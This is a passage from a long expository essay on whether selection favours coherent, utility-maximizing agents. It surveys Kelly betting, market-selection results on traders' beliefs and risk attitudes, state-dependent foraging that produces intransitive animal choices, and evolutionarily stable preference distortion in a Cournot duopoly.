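The economist Paul Samuelson, in *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (reprinted in 2011), objected to the idea that everyone who plays for long enough should therefore follow Kelly's rule. Fastest growth is the right aim for someone whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, but not for everyone else. For a more cautious gambler with a utility of −1/w, where w is final wealth, the best stake on the same coin is about 10%, however many tosses remain. After 1,000 tosses, a Kelly gambler with the same starting wealth will typically have about 150 times as much as she does. She still prefers her own plan, because her utility gives great weight to the rare runs in which the Kelly gambler loses nearly everything.

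Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, accepts that such runs happen and illustrates this with a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14%. In 1,000 trials starting from $1,000, the Kelly gambler finished ahead 870 times and with more than $100,000 in 166 trials, but one trial left the gambler with only $18. A gambler who staked half as much finished ahead 954 times and never had less than $145, but made more than $100,000 only once.

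Samuelson's objection is correct as a claim about what people should do, and a cautious gambler isn't making a mistake. But it doesn't affect the claim about selection, which is only about who ends up with the money. He conceded in *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979, reprinted in 2011) that someone who maximizes the average logarithm of wealth will beat him with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of plays grows.

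A reckless strategy might still survive if enough people follow it. In 1991 the economist Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued that most overconfident traders fail, but that a lucky few grow rich so fast that the group's share of wealth rises. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, reply that the argument works only for an infinite group. Suppose a million gamblers each bet everything on a separate coin every round. Their combined wealth at first grows by about 20% a round, far faster than that of a million Kelly gamblers. But only about 6,000 gamblers are left after ten rounds, about one after 27, and soon none. Which group is ahead therefore depends on how long selection has run, and an observer who arrived in the tenth round would find the reckless group in the lead.

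### Two traders and one coin

The casino never changed its odds, but odds usually depend on what people bet. Suppose two gamblers, a woman and a man, bet against each other on the same coin. She correctly believes that it lands heads with probability 0.6, and he believes the probability is 0.5. Before each toss they trade tickets that pay $1 on heads and tickets that pay $1 on tails. If a heads ticket costs m dollars, a tails ticket costs 1 − m dollars.

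Both have logarithmic utility, so both follow Kelly's rule. At these prices, a trader whose belief p is above m spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on heads tickets, and a trader whose belief is below m spends a fraction (m − p)/m on tails tickets. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) shows that the price that balances such a market is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

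If each starts with $100, a heads ticket costs 55 cents. She spends $11.11 on 20.2 heads tickets, and he spends $9.09 on the same number of tails tickets. If the coin lands heads, she has $109.09, or 54.5% of the total. If it lands tails, she has $88.89, or 44.4%.

Bayes' rule gives the same percentages. Suppose an observer initially thinks the coin's true probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.5. After one head, the probability of the 0.6 hypothesis is (0.5 × 0.6)/0.55, or 54.5%. After one tail instead, it is (0.5 × 0.4)/0.45, or 44.4%. In general, each toss multiplies a trader's share of the wealth by the probability she gave the result, divided by the price of a ticket on that result. Bayes' rule updates the probability of a hypothesis in the same way, with the observer's overall probability of the result in place of the price.

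So the market can learn although nobody in it does. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders with fixed beliefs spread at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds the price closely followed the observed frequency of the event, purely because wealth moved from inaccurate traders to accurate ones. (The distribution of wealth is also the hidden state in Wentworth's account of a market as a group of subagents.)

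They also proved a limit on the market's error that holds for any sequence of results. A forecaster's error on each toss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The market's total error is never more than ln(1/w) above that of any trader who started with a share w of the wealth. For a trader who started with 1%, this limit is about 4.6, however long the market runs. The limit on AIXI's prediction error has the same form, with an environment's starting weight in place of a trader's starting share of the wealth.

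The trader with the true belief does well in this market, but not in the way Kelly's formula for fixed odds predicts. The growth figures below are expected changes in log wealth per toss.

| Her share of the wealth | Price of a heads ticket | Fraction of her wealth that she stakes | Her growth | His growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | $0.50 | 20% | 0.0201 | 0 |
| One half | $0.55 | 11% | 0.0051 | −0.0150 |
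| Nine tenths | $0.59 | 2.4% | 0.0002 | −0.0199 |

When the gambler is poor, the other bettor sets the price, and she faces the same odds as at the casino. As she gets richer, the price approaches her own belief, and she can no longer profit from it. Her wealth couldn't keep growing at 2% a toss in any case, because she can only win what he has.

The gap between her growth and his is 0.0201 in every row because it doesn't depend on m. A heads ticket and a tails ticket together are worth exactly a dollar, so holding cash is the same as holding equal numbers of both. We can therefore treat each trader as splitting all their wealth between the two kinds of ticket. She puts 60% on heads, and he puts 50%. A head multiplies her wealth by 0.6/m and his by 0.5/m, so it multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 1.2, whatever m is. A tail multiplies the ratio by 0.8. After 60 heads in 100 tosses,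 she has about 7.5 times as much as he does, or 88% of the total.

The price cancels out when we compare two traders' returns, so a trader gains on her rival fastest by dividing her wealth in proportion to the true probabilities. Kelly had found something similar for horse racing, where a gambler who can bet on every horse and pays no commission should ignore the posted odds.

Beygelzimer and colleagues assume that traders ignore their own effect on the price, which is strange for someone who owns half the wealth. Suppose that she takes it into account and wants to grow as much as possible on the next toss, while he goes on following Kelly's rule. She will hold back, putting only 56.7% of her wealth on heads, so that the price is 53.4 cents. This raises her expected growth from 0.0051 to 0.0067. But it also reduces his losses, and she now gains on him by 0.0179 a toss instead of 0.0201. If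 what counts is her share of the wealth relative to his, she does better by behaving as if she couldn't move the price. (A rival who could see her belief and respond to it directly would change the problem again.)

The assumption that choices are independent fails here, because each bet changes how wealth is divided and so changes the odds on later bets. The trader is embedded in the second of the two senses, like the feeble twin, since her wealth helps determine which traders do well. Kelly's comparison between rivals still holds, but wealth no longer grows at the steady rate he calculated.

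### The market selection hypothesis

Economists relied on this kind of selection long before anyone worked out the details. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that firms that don't maximize profits lose resources to firms that do, so economists can safely assume that firms maximize profits. Others extended the argument to investors, expecting the best forecasters to grow rich and make prices accurate. Lawrence Blume and David Easley called this the market selection hypothesis.

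The version about firms has a problem like Samuelson's. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner proved that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends almost surely goes bankrupt (described in Blume and Easley 2007, *Market Competition and Selection*). It pays its owners so much that a long enough run of bad luck uses up its reserves, so the firms that last are ones that serve their owners less well.

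For investors, Blume and Easley published one of the early formal results in 1992. They assumed that prices come from trading and that every trader saves the same fraction of her wealth. A trader who maximizes expected log wealth and has accurate beliefs then ends up with all the wealth. If nobody maximizes log wealth, accurate beliefs may not be enough. Suppose a trader knows that a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and her utility is wealth to the power of two thirds. At even odds she will stake 54% of her wealth, and her log wealth will fall by an average of 0.053 per toss. While her share of the wealth is small, she loses ground to a rival who wrongly believes the coin is fair and so hardly bets. Selection here favours a betting rule, and a trader with false beliefs may follow that rule more closely than one with true beliefs.

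This result depended on everyone saving at the same rate. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save as well as what to bet on. He found that if some traders predict accurately and all are equally patient, every trader who survives predicts accurately, whatever their attitudes to risk. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to a much wider class of economies with complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on every possible future.

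To see why attitudes to risk drop out, suppose that the two traders can buy consumption in advance for every possible history of tosses. Each buys until the extra utility of a little more consumption, multiplied by the probability that she or he gives to that history, is in proportion to its price. They face the same prices, so

(his marginal utility)/(her marginal utility) = constant × (her probability of the history)/(his probability of the history).

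After 600 heads in 1,000 tosses, the ratio of probabilities on the right is about 560 million. Her marginal utility can't be close to zero, because she can't consume more than the whole economy produces. His must therefore be enormous, which is possible only if he consumes almost nothing. If they began as equals and both have logarithmic utility, she now consumes 560 million times as much as he does. If both have the more cautious utility −1/c, where c is consumption, she consumes only about 24,000 times as much, so his consumption still shrinks toward zero, but more slowly.

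Blume and Easley (2007) give a more intuitive explanation. One trader is certain that half of the tosses will land heads in the long run, so he willingly sells everything he would have owned in any future where the proportion is 60%. Another trader buys it. The proportion turns out to be 60%, so he is left with nothing.

The bold trader survives in this setting too, as long as her beliefs are true. She can plan her consumption for every history instead of saving a fixed fraction. Her marginal utility rises without limit as her consumption approaches zero, so she always keeps something for the histories she considers possible. The theorem requires every trader's utility to have this property, so it doesn't cover a gambler who cares only about expected money.

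### Patience, growth and learning

Patience can make up for false beliefs. For repeated independent events, Blume and Easley give each trader a survival index,

ln β − D,

where β is the weight that the trader gives to the next period relative to this one, and D is the average log of the true probability divided by the trader's. D is zero for her and 0.0201 for him. If β is 0.95 for her and 0.98 for him, her index is −0.051 and his is −0.040. A trader without the highest index vanishes, so she disappears from the market, and the price settles at his false belief of 0.5.

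The economy must also be bounded, meaning that its total output neither grows without limit nor shrinks towards zero. Otherwise the shape of the utility function matters again. Suppose the two traders are equally patient and output grows by 3% a period. If her utility is −1/c and his is logarithmic, he drives her out of the market despite his false belief. She saves too little because she expects to be much richer later and to have little use for the extra consumption. Blume and Easley point out that the same would happen without any uncertainty. The outcome depends on how willing a trader is to move consumption from one period to another, although the same parameter of the utility function also measures attitude to risk.

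Selection also cannot produce beliefs that nobody holds. Suppose the true probability is 0.6 and two equally patient traders believe 0.5 and 0.65. The second trader is closer to the truth and eventually holds nearly all the wealth, so the price converges to 0.65. If the second trader had kept only two thirds of the wealth, the wealth-weighted average would have been exactly right. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* describes this as a general weakness of the earlier models, since selecting the most accurate trader loses any accuracy the market gains when opposite errors cancel. It finds conditions under which the price can be more accurate if some traders' beliefs depend on the market's consensus.

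Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that staking a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount with the belief λp + (1 − λ)m, which lies between the trader's own belief p and the price m. Suppose that the Kelly traders who believe 0.5 and 0.65 both stake a fifth of the Kelly amount. At a price of 0.62, they bet as if they believed 0.596 and 0.626, so the first gains on the second. At 0.58, they bet as if they believed 0.564 and 0.594, so the second gains on the first. The price keeps fluctuating around 0.606, much closer to the truth than either trader's belief, and neither trader drives the other out.

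Among traders who learn by Bayes' rule, those with less to learn gain wealth relative to those with more. If two traders both come to know the true probabilities, but one has to estimate an unnecessary extra number, her wealth relative to the other's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√t after t periods, which is a factor of about 100 over 10,000 periods. A trader whose beliefs eventually become accurate may therefore still fail to survive against one whose beliefs became accurate sooner.

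Even in complete markets, some traders who fail to maximize expected utility can survive. Suppose a trader thinks the probability of heads is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7, and judges every bet by the worst case in that range. At a price of 60 cents she will neither buy nor sell heads tickets, so she keeps what she has and survives without affecting the price. Blume and Easley report a result by Scott Condie that such traders can survive as long as the economy's total output doesn't vary. If it does vary, somebody has to bear the risk and earns a return for doing so. An accurate expected-utility maximizer then drives these traders out, provided the true probability lies strictly inside their range.

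### Bets that nobody can make

Markets are incomplete when traders can't bet on some of the things they disagree about. An accurate trader may then have no way to profit from a rival's mistake, and the mistake may even help the rival.

Blume and Easley (2008) construct an example in which two traders can save only by buying a single asset. Money invested in it always doubles by the next period. A realist knows this, but an optimist always expects the money to triple. Both are equally patient, and both have utility proportional to the square root of consumption. Given these preferences, the best fraction of their wealth to save is the multiple they expect divided by eight. The realist therefore saves 2/8 of her wealth and the optimist saves 3/8 of his.

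In fact, the savings of both people double. The realist begins the next period with half of her previous wealth and the optimist with three quarters of his, so the ratio of his wealth to hers rises by half each period. If they start with equal wealth, she has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods. Saving a quarter of her wealth is still the best choice for her. If she could sell him a ticket that pays only when the asset triples, she would take his money every period. Blume and Easley found that adding the missing assets to a more complicated version of the example reverses the result.

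Who wins this contest depends on the traders' utility function. With logarithmic utility, each would save the same fraction whatever return they expected, so the optimist would gain no advantage. With the utility −1/c, traders save less when they expect higher returns, so the optimist would fall behind. Sandroni noted that traders with logarithmic utility and accurate beliefs are favoured even when markets are incomplete.

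The optimist is an invented case, but Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that the problem is general. In a large class of incomplete markets, any trader who survives could have made exactly the same trades with false beliefs. In complete markets, every future has its own price, so only one set of beliefs fits her trades. When there are fewer assets than possible futures, many sets of beliefs fit, so selection on trading results can't single out the true one. Coury and Sciubba also construct economies in which a trader with false beliefs survives and affects prices, despite being less patient than an accurate rival.

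Traders may also differ in which bets are open to them. Guerdjikova and Quiggin (2019) study markets in which some traders can buy only a coarser range of assets than others. If all traders have the same correct beliefs and the same patience, and each trader's range fits inside the next one's, they all survive, including those with the most restricted access.

### A trader who copies the leader

The tests of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley compare traders in pairs. A trader vanishes if some rival is permanently more accurate. But the market price depends on every trader, and a trader can vanish even when no single rival is permanently more accurate.

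Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, illustrates this with a trader who always adopts the beliefs of the richest trader. Suppose a coin is fair, and two equally wealthy traders with logarithmic utility believe the probability of heads is 0.6 and 0.4. They are equally wrong, so the lead passes back and forth between them forever. The copier switches only after the lead changes, so on the toss that changes it, she assigns a probability of 0.4 to the result while the new leader assigns 0.6. This leaves her with a third less, relative to the new leader, than if she had switched before that toss. These losses accumulate until she has nothing, even though each of the other two repeatedly falls behind her.

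Sandroni's test doesn't detect that she vanishes, and Blume and Easley's 2006 test wrongly implies that she takes over the market. Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, had already shown that the 2006 test can give wrong answers. His later paper replaces it with a test that compares each trader with the whole market. In a bounded economy with complete markets and equally patient traders, a trader vanishes if and only if the probability she gave to the actual history becomes negligible compared with the average probability that all the traders gave it. In the long run, this average behaves like the market's prices, even when the traders' utilities aren't logarithmic.

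The new test confirms the main result about accurate beliefs and corrects it for markets where no trader's beliefs are accurate. Massari also found that adding a third trader can reverse which of two disappearing traders disappears faster, because the trader who comes to dominate the market sets the prices at which the others trade.

Blume and Easley had found a related problem with their own index. A trader with the highest index may still vanish if others have the same index. When each event has at least four possible results, this can happen to a trader who has more accurate beliefs than her rivals but is less patient. Her beliefs must lie, in a certain sense, between theirs, so that at any given time one of the more extreme traders has had better luck than she has.

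### Accurate beliefs without logarithmic utility

Selection favours both accurate beliefs and logarithmic utility in the gambler at the casino, who needs the right probability and the right stake. When her bets move the market, the conditions under which selection favours accurate beliefs differ from those under which it favours logarithmic utility.

Selection favours accurate beliefs if traders can bet on everything they disagree about, are equally patient and live in a bounded economy, and at least one of them has accurate beliefs. This holds even if the accurate trader's bets move the price, and whatever her attitude to risk. Logarithmic utility gives a lasting advantage when savings rates are fixed and equal, and it protects an accurate trader in some incomplete markets. In complete, bounded markets where traders choose their own savings, traders with quite different utilities can survive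 together indefinitely. Success in such a market is therefore evidence of a trader's beliefs but very little evidence of her preferences.

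## An animal whose choices are linked by its own body

An animal carries its energy reserves from one meal to the next, much as a gambler carries her wealth from one bet to the next. Biologists who study foraging have often made an argument like the market selection hypothesis. Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, so an animal that values each food by its contribution to survival and reproduction, and takes the more valuable of any two options, should outcompete animals that choose differently. Its choices should also be transitive, because a ranking by fixed numbers contains no cycles.

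The argument works if one meal has no effect on the next. But an animal's body links the choices that an experimenter records separately. A choice experiment compares two options at a time, whereas selection depends on how the animal fares over its whole life.

### The last meal before dark

A small bird in winter can't feed at night, so it must reach dusk with enough energy to last until morning. Suppose it needs four units at dusk and has one meal left. Three kinds of meal exist, and each brings one unit on average. The bird's chance of surviving the night depends on the meal and on what it has already stored:

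| Reserves before the meal | One unit for certain | Even chance of two units or none | One-in-three chance of three units, otherwise none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 units | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 1 unit | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

With three units in reserve, the bird should take the certain unit. With two, it would certainly die if it took the certain unit, so it should take the even chance. With one, it can survive only by taking the long shot.

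The table illustrates the energy budget rule, which dates from 1981. Houston and Rosenström (2023), in *A critical review of risk-sensitive foraging*, state it for two options with the same average yield. The bird should take the more variable option if the average yield would leave it short of what it needs by dusk, and the steadier one otherwise. Such models are called state-dependent because the best choice depends on the animal's condition as well as the food.

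The best choice also depends on how many meals are left. A bird with two units and two meals left can be sure to survive by taking the certain unit both times, but if it still has two units when only one meal is left, the certain unit is its worst choice. Once the model includes later meals and later days, reserves just below the threshold have some value, and reserves just above it are no longer as good as larger ones.

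With a second threshold, a moderate amount of risk can be better than either none or a lot. In Houston and Rosenström's example, surviving the night is worth 5 and surviving with enough energy to breed is worth 7. Suppose a bird needs 10 units of energy to survive and 12 to breed as well, and each of its options would leave it with 11 on average. A steady option leaves it with exactly 11, which is worth 5. An option that leaves it with 10 or 12, with equal chances, is worth 6 on average. One that leaves it with 8 or 14, with equal chances, is worth only 3.5, because half the time the bird dies. The bird should therefore choose the moderate risk, as rufous hummingbirds did in an experiment that Houston and Rosenström cite.

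### A cycle in one bird's choices

Suppose now that the bird begins each afternoon with one unit and has two meals before dusk. The first is whatever it happens to find, which is two units on 40% of days, one unit on 30% and nothing on 30%. It then has three, two or one units in reserve. For the second meal, an experimenter who can't see these reserves offers it two of the three options in the table. The bird always picks the one that gives it the better chance of surviving, and picks at random if neither can save it. Over many days, the experimenter records the following:

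- The bird takes the certain unit over the even chance on 55% of days. These are all the days when it has three units and half of those when it has one.
- It takes the even chance over the long shot on 70% of days.
- It takes the long shot over the certain unit on 60% of days.

The bird's choices form a full cycle, even though it never makes a mistake and the experimenter tested every pair on the same mix of days. The cycle has the same structure as the voting paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century, in which one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A. The bird's three conditions correspond to three groups of voters.

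Selection would favour this bird over a consistent one. If all three meals were always on offer, it would survive on 65% of days. A rival with a fixed ranking would do best by taking the certain unit every time, and would survive on 40% of days.

In 2007 the biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer used a state-dependent model to show that an animal that maximizes its fitness can violate transitivity. A simple remedy, both here and in the example above, is to measure the animal's reserves before each test. A cycle that comes only from changes in the reserves disappears when the experimenter compares choices made at the same level of reserves.

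### When the options are also evidence

That remedy fails if the options in front of the animal indicate what it will find later. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (McNamara, Trimmer and Houston, 2014) showed that in this case an animal that gathers food at the highest possible rate can violate transitivity. The University of Bristol's *Inconsistent preferences can be preferred by natural selection* explains that, for example, an animal that prefers an orange to a banana and a banana to an apple needn't prefer the orange to the apple, because each fruit takes a different time to eat.

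Eating times alone can't produce a cycle, however. If a minute always has the same value, the animal can subtract the value of the eating time from each fruit's energy and rank the fruits by the result. A cycle requires the value of a minute to depend on which fruits are on offer.

For example, a bird has 30 minutes of daylight left. A bunch of berries gives it 2 units of energy and takes 10 minutes, a grub gives 3 and takes 20, and a nut gives 4 and takes 30. It spends any remaining time searching nearby, which brings 1.5 units per 10 minutes in a rich place and 0.5 in a poor one. Its total by dusk is:

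| | Berries first | Grub first | Nut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich place | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Poor place | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Suppose the bird finds berries next to a grub, or a grub next to a nut, only in rich places, and finds berries next to a nut only in poor places. It should then take the berries over the grub, the grub over the nut, and the nut over the berries, even if it is equally hungry in all three tests.

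The same bird can also violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding an inferior option shouldn't change the choice between the others. Suppose a withered berry, worth 1 unit and taking 10 minutes to eat, grows only in poor places. If the experimenter puts a withered berry beside the good berries and the grub, the bird should switch from the good berries to the grub, even though it would never eat the withered berry.

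In a laboratory, the experimenter chooses the options, so they no longer carry information about the surroundings. If a bird still followed its old rule, the experimenter could lead it around the cycle and take something from it at each swap, as with the trader who has circular preferences. Selection would not remove this weakness if nobody offered the bird's ancestors such swaps.

The starlings in Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), *Irrational choice and the value of information*, seem to follow a rule of this kind. They chose between options with different probabilities of delayed food. They strongly preferred an option that signalled straight away whether food was coming, even when its probability of food was lower, and so they lost food. They showed no such preference when the signal came just before the outcome. In neither case could they act on the information. In the wild,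 a predator that learns early that its prey has escaped can give up the chase and look for something else. Vasconcelos and colleagues calculated that the starlings' preferences would maximize their gains if they could use the information this way.

### Jays, starlings and worms

The best-known test of transitivity in a wild bird took place in Algonquin Park, Ontario, in 1997. The ecologist Thomas Waite offered twelve semi-tame gray jays raisins inside wire-mesh tubes. Gray jays store food for the winter, and going deeper into a tube presumably feels more dangerous to them. The options were one raisin 28 cm inside a tube, two raisins at 42 cm, and three raisins at 56 cm. Each jay made 50 choices between each pair of options, and Waite varied the order of the tests across birds.

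On average the jays chose one raisin over two in 71% of trials and two over three in 82%. All twelve favoured the smaller number in both tests. If their preferences were transitive, they should also have strongly preferred one raisin to three, but they chose the single raisin in only 48% of trials, and no jay significantly preferred it. Three jays significantly preferred the three raisins, but these preferences were no longer significant after Waite corrected for the number of tests. The jays' choices therefore clearly violated transitivity, but the experiment did not demonstrate a cycle.

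Waite suggested two explanations. The jays may have used a simple rule, such as going deeper only when the larger reward is much larger. Or the value of each option may have depended on the alternative, as in a model that Houston published in 1997. The animal in that model aims for the highest long-term rate of food but makes occasional errors. Waite did not claim that the jays' choices were adaptive. Houston's model can explain only part of such a pattern, because its animal chooses the option with the better rate at least half of the time, so a preference can become weaker than transitivity would suggest but can't reverse.

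A third possibility is that the jays' condition changed. Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, point out that experimenters can describe options to people but have to train animals by letting them eat, so different sets of options leave the animals with different amounts of food. They apply this to another experiment with gray jays, in which birds that had chosen between one raisin and three later took fewer risks for a large reward than birds that had only been offered single raisins. The first group had collected about 62 raisins each and the second about 25, so the second group may have had more to gain.

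This explanation doesn't fit the twelve jays well. Their choices imply that they collected about 65 raisins in the test of one against two, and about 102 in the test of one against three. If fuller stores made them more cautious, they should have chosen the single nearby raisin more often in the second test, but they chose it less often. Only one bird's choices changed significantly during that test, shifting towards the three raisins as its store grew. A different effect of condition could still be responsible, since Schuck-Paim and colleagues stress that the direction of such effects is hard to predict.

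Their own experiment with European starlings separated the effects of condition and context. The birds chose between a larger meal after a longer delay and a smaller meal after a shorter one. During training they also met one of two decoys, inferior options that brought different amounts of food. Six birds were left with the resulting difference in intake, and another six received extra food that removed it.

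The first group tended to choose the larger meal more often under the poorer decoy (p = 0.06), and comparing choices across treatments produced an apparent violation of rationality. In the second group, the decoys made no detectable difference (p = 0.68). In a separate test without decoys, changing the birds' intake shifted their preferences. These results show that condition can produce apparent irrationality. They are weaker evidence that the decoys had no other effect, because a small effect could easily go undetected in a group of six birds. An earlier study of starlings choosing between fixed and variable rewards, *Context-dependent foraging choices in risk-sensitive starlings* (Bateson, 2002), found no overall violation of transitivity but some influence of context.

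Hunger can also make choices more consistent. *Hunger enhances consistent economic choices in non-human primates* (2017) compared monkeys' choices among foods when they were sated, partly sated and hungry. One sated monkey had cyclic preferences among several sets of foods. It faced most pairs only twice, so some of these cycles may reflect near-indifference. But a state-dependent model would predict more consistent choices in hungry animals if errors are more common when they do less harm.

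The clearest preference cycle comes from nematode worms, which have very small nervous systems. In *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* (2019), worms preferred the odour trimethylthiazole to isoamyl alcohol, and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to trimethylthiazole. The experimenters ruled out a voting paradox among worms with different rankings and traced the effect to interactions inside single sensory neurons, so hunger is not needed to explain it. They found the cycle by searching for doses that would produce it, so the result shows that such cycles are possible but not that they are common.

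Most published tests find transitive choices. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* (2023) lists examples in primates, birds, fish, bees, flies, nematodes and slime moulds. In one test, male fruit flies choosing among females from ten genetic strains ranked all ten without a cycle. If coin tosses had decided the 45 pairings, the chance of this would have been about one in ten million. As the worm study notes, transitive choices between pairs don't establish that an animal maximizes a utility function, because such tests usually ignore amounts and so can't show whether the animal consistently prefers more to less. The study tested amounts as well, and found that worms choosing between foods behaved as if they maximized utility. Members of one species can therefore choose consistently among foods but intransitively among odours.

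### Putting the body into the outcome

A defender of the classical argument can accept all these models. The bird in the first example has coherent preferences about surviving until morning. "One unit of food" isn't an outcome for it, because with that unit it survives if it has three units in reserve and dies if it has two. Once outcomes include the state of the body at dusk, a single policy maximizes expected fitness over the whole day, and the cycle disappears. The bird that took the nut over the berries is also coherent if its outcomes include everything it will eat before dark. *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* (2025), a study of a bias in monkeys' food choices, similarly argues that choices that break economic axioms may still be good for an animal's fitness.

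This reply resembles redescribing outcomes to make any trader look consistent, but biologists can make it testable. Economists usually infer utility from choices. Houston and Rosenström instead equate an outcome's value with reproductive value, an animal's expected contribution to future generations. A biologist can in principle calculate this without observing any choices. The table of survival chances at dusk is one such calculation, and a bird with two units in reserve that took the certain unit would refute its prediction.

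Animals often behave contrary to such predictions. Houston and Rosenström report a 2013 review in which only 10 of 35 studies found the predicted switch between steady and variable amounts when experimenters changed the animals' energy budgets. The energy budget rule also never gives an animal a reason to abandon a variable option after a loss, because a loss leaves the animal further below its target. Yet monkeys often repeat a gamble after a win and abandon it after a loss.

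The defender can answer that the experimenters may have calculated the wrong values, since the animals evolved in a more complicated environment than a laboratory. The defender may well be right, but each appeal to an unknown ancestral environment makes the theory harder to test. The calculation also depends on how selection worked in that environment. *Evolutionary selection pressures give rise to risky preferences in value-based decision-making* (2026) found in simulations that risky preferences can become competitive as selection pressure increases, even though risk neutrality may be best for a lone chooser facing stable payoffs. If fitness also depends on which competitors are present, it may not rank the policies themselves consistently. *Frequency-dependent fitness effects are ubiquitous* (2025) found strains whose measured advantages over one another were not additive.

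Even when the theory is right, its predictions are much less accurate if the observer doesn't know the animal's condition. If the experimenter in the first example knows how often the bird makes each choice and always predicts the more common one, the predictions will be right on 55%, 70% and 60% of days for the three pairs. Someone who also knew the bird's reserves would be right on 85%, 100% and 100% of days, missing only when the bird was doomed and picked at random. An observer who saw only the first two pairs and relied on transitivity for the third would predict the certain unit over the long shot and be right on only 40% of days.

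Knowing which animal is choosing doesn't help the observer much. In the *Fatness and fitness* (2016) model, all the animals in an environment forage whenever their reserves fall below the same level. Their reserves still differ because of luck in finding food, and an animal that is fat today may be thin later. So the observer has to measure the reserves at the time of the choice.

A single measurement of the animal's reserves may be enough, however. *Trust your gut* (2018) compared strategies for a forager that doesn't know whether food is currently plentiful. One strategy estimated this by Bayes' rule from everything the animal had found, and another responded only to its present reserves. The second did almost as well, because low reserves are themselves a sign that food has been scarce. If real animals rely on such a rule, an observer could predict much of their behaviour from their weight,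 without reconstructing their histories. But weighing a bird would not reveal what it can learn about its surroundings from the berries and the nut. For that, the observer would have to know which foods occurred together where the bird's ancestors lived.

We can make some predictions without knowing the animal's condition. In the first example, two certain units are at least as good as one at every level of reserves, so a bird that regularly took one would be wasting food in the sense used in coherence arguments. Selection should remove that habit if a better variant is available. We have no similar reason to expect selection to produce a fixed ranking of different foods, or of safe and risky meals, when the effects of one choice on the animal's body carry over to the next. A cycle among such options doesn't show that an animal is badly adapted, and a bird that always preferred the certain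 unit would have transitive preferences but starve more often.

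## A player whose preferences others can see

Rivals and partners, unlike the bird's berries and grubs, may treat an agent differently because of what it wants. This effect is missing from the usual evolutionary argument that agents who maximize their real payoff (such as profit or number of offspring) outcompete the rest.

In *What to Maximize If You Must*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2002) proved that the argument fails when players can see one another's preferences. In almost every game, and for almost every way of distorting a player's preferences, some amount of distortion raises the player's real payoff because opponents who see it play differently. A selection process that rewards real payoffs therefore doesn't lead to a population of payoff maximizers.

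### Two firms and one price

Suppose two firms make the same product at no cost, and the price is 1 minus their total output. A firm that produces x while its rival produces y earns x(1 − x − y), so its most profitable output is (1 − y)/2. If both firms maximize profit, each produces 1/3, the price is 1/3 and each earns 1/9, or 0.111.

Now suppose that one firm's manager acts as if each unit earned an extra 0.25. She may overestimate demand, or the owners may pay her a bonus on sales. Her preferred output is (1.25 − y)/2. The rival knows this and still maximizes its own profit. The only outputs that are best replies to each other are now 0.5 for her firm and 0.25 for the rival. The price falls to 0.25, so her firm earns 0.125 and the rival earns 0.0625.

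The manager produces more than the most profitable output. With the rival producing 0.25, her firm could earn 0.141 if she produced only 0.375. The firm still gains from her distorted preferences because the rival expects her to produce a lot and cuts back. If the rival can't see the distortion, it produces 1/3 as usual. She then produces 0.458, the price falls to 0.208 and her firm earns 0.095, which is less than it would earn if her preferences weren't distorted.

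The assumption that fails here is the fixed interface. A manager who secretly chose to produce 0.5 would face a rival producing 1/3, and her firm would earn only 0.083. The same output earns 0.125 when the rival knows in advance what kind of manager will choose it. (A predictor who reads an agent's program before the agent chooses creates a similar problem.)

### Why small distortions pay

A much smaller distortion makes the reason easier to see. If the manager acts as if each unit earned an extra 0.01, her firm produces 0.34 and the rival produces 0.33. Two things have changed:

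- **Her own output.** She produces 0.0067 more than the best reply to a rival producing 1/3. Profit is nearly flat around its maximum, so this costs only the square of 0.0067, or about 0.00004.
- **The rival's output.** The rival produces 0.0033 less, which raises the price of all 0.34 units she sells. This is worth about 0.0011, roughly 25 times the cost.

If the distortion were ten times smaller, the gain would be about ten times smaller, but the loss would be a hundred times smaller. Mathematicians call the gain first-order and the loss second-order.

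The general proof has the same structure. When a player's preferences become slightly distorted, her real payoff changes at the rate

(effect of her action on her payoff) × (change in her action) + (effect of her opponent's action on her payoff) × (change in her opponent's action).

She was already choosing her best action before the distortion, so a small change in that action has no first-order effect on her payoff, and the first product is zero. The second product is zero only if the opponent's action doesn't affect her payoff, the opponent doesn't react, or several effects cancel exactly. Heifetz and colleagues proved that almost any slight change to the payoffs or to the distortion removes such coincidences.

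The theorem doesn't determine the direction of the distortion. If a little altruism lowers a player's payoff, a little spite will usually raise it. More distortion isn't always better, either. In the duopoly, a firm facing a profit maximizer does best with a bonus of 0.25, and any bonus above 0.5 leaves it worse off than no bonus.

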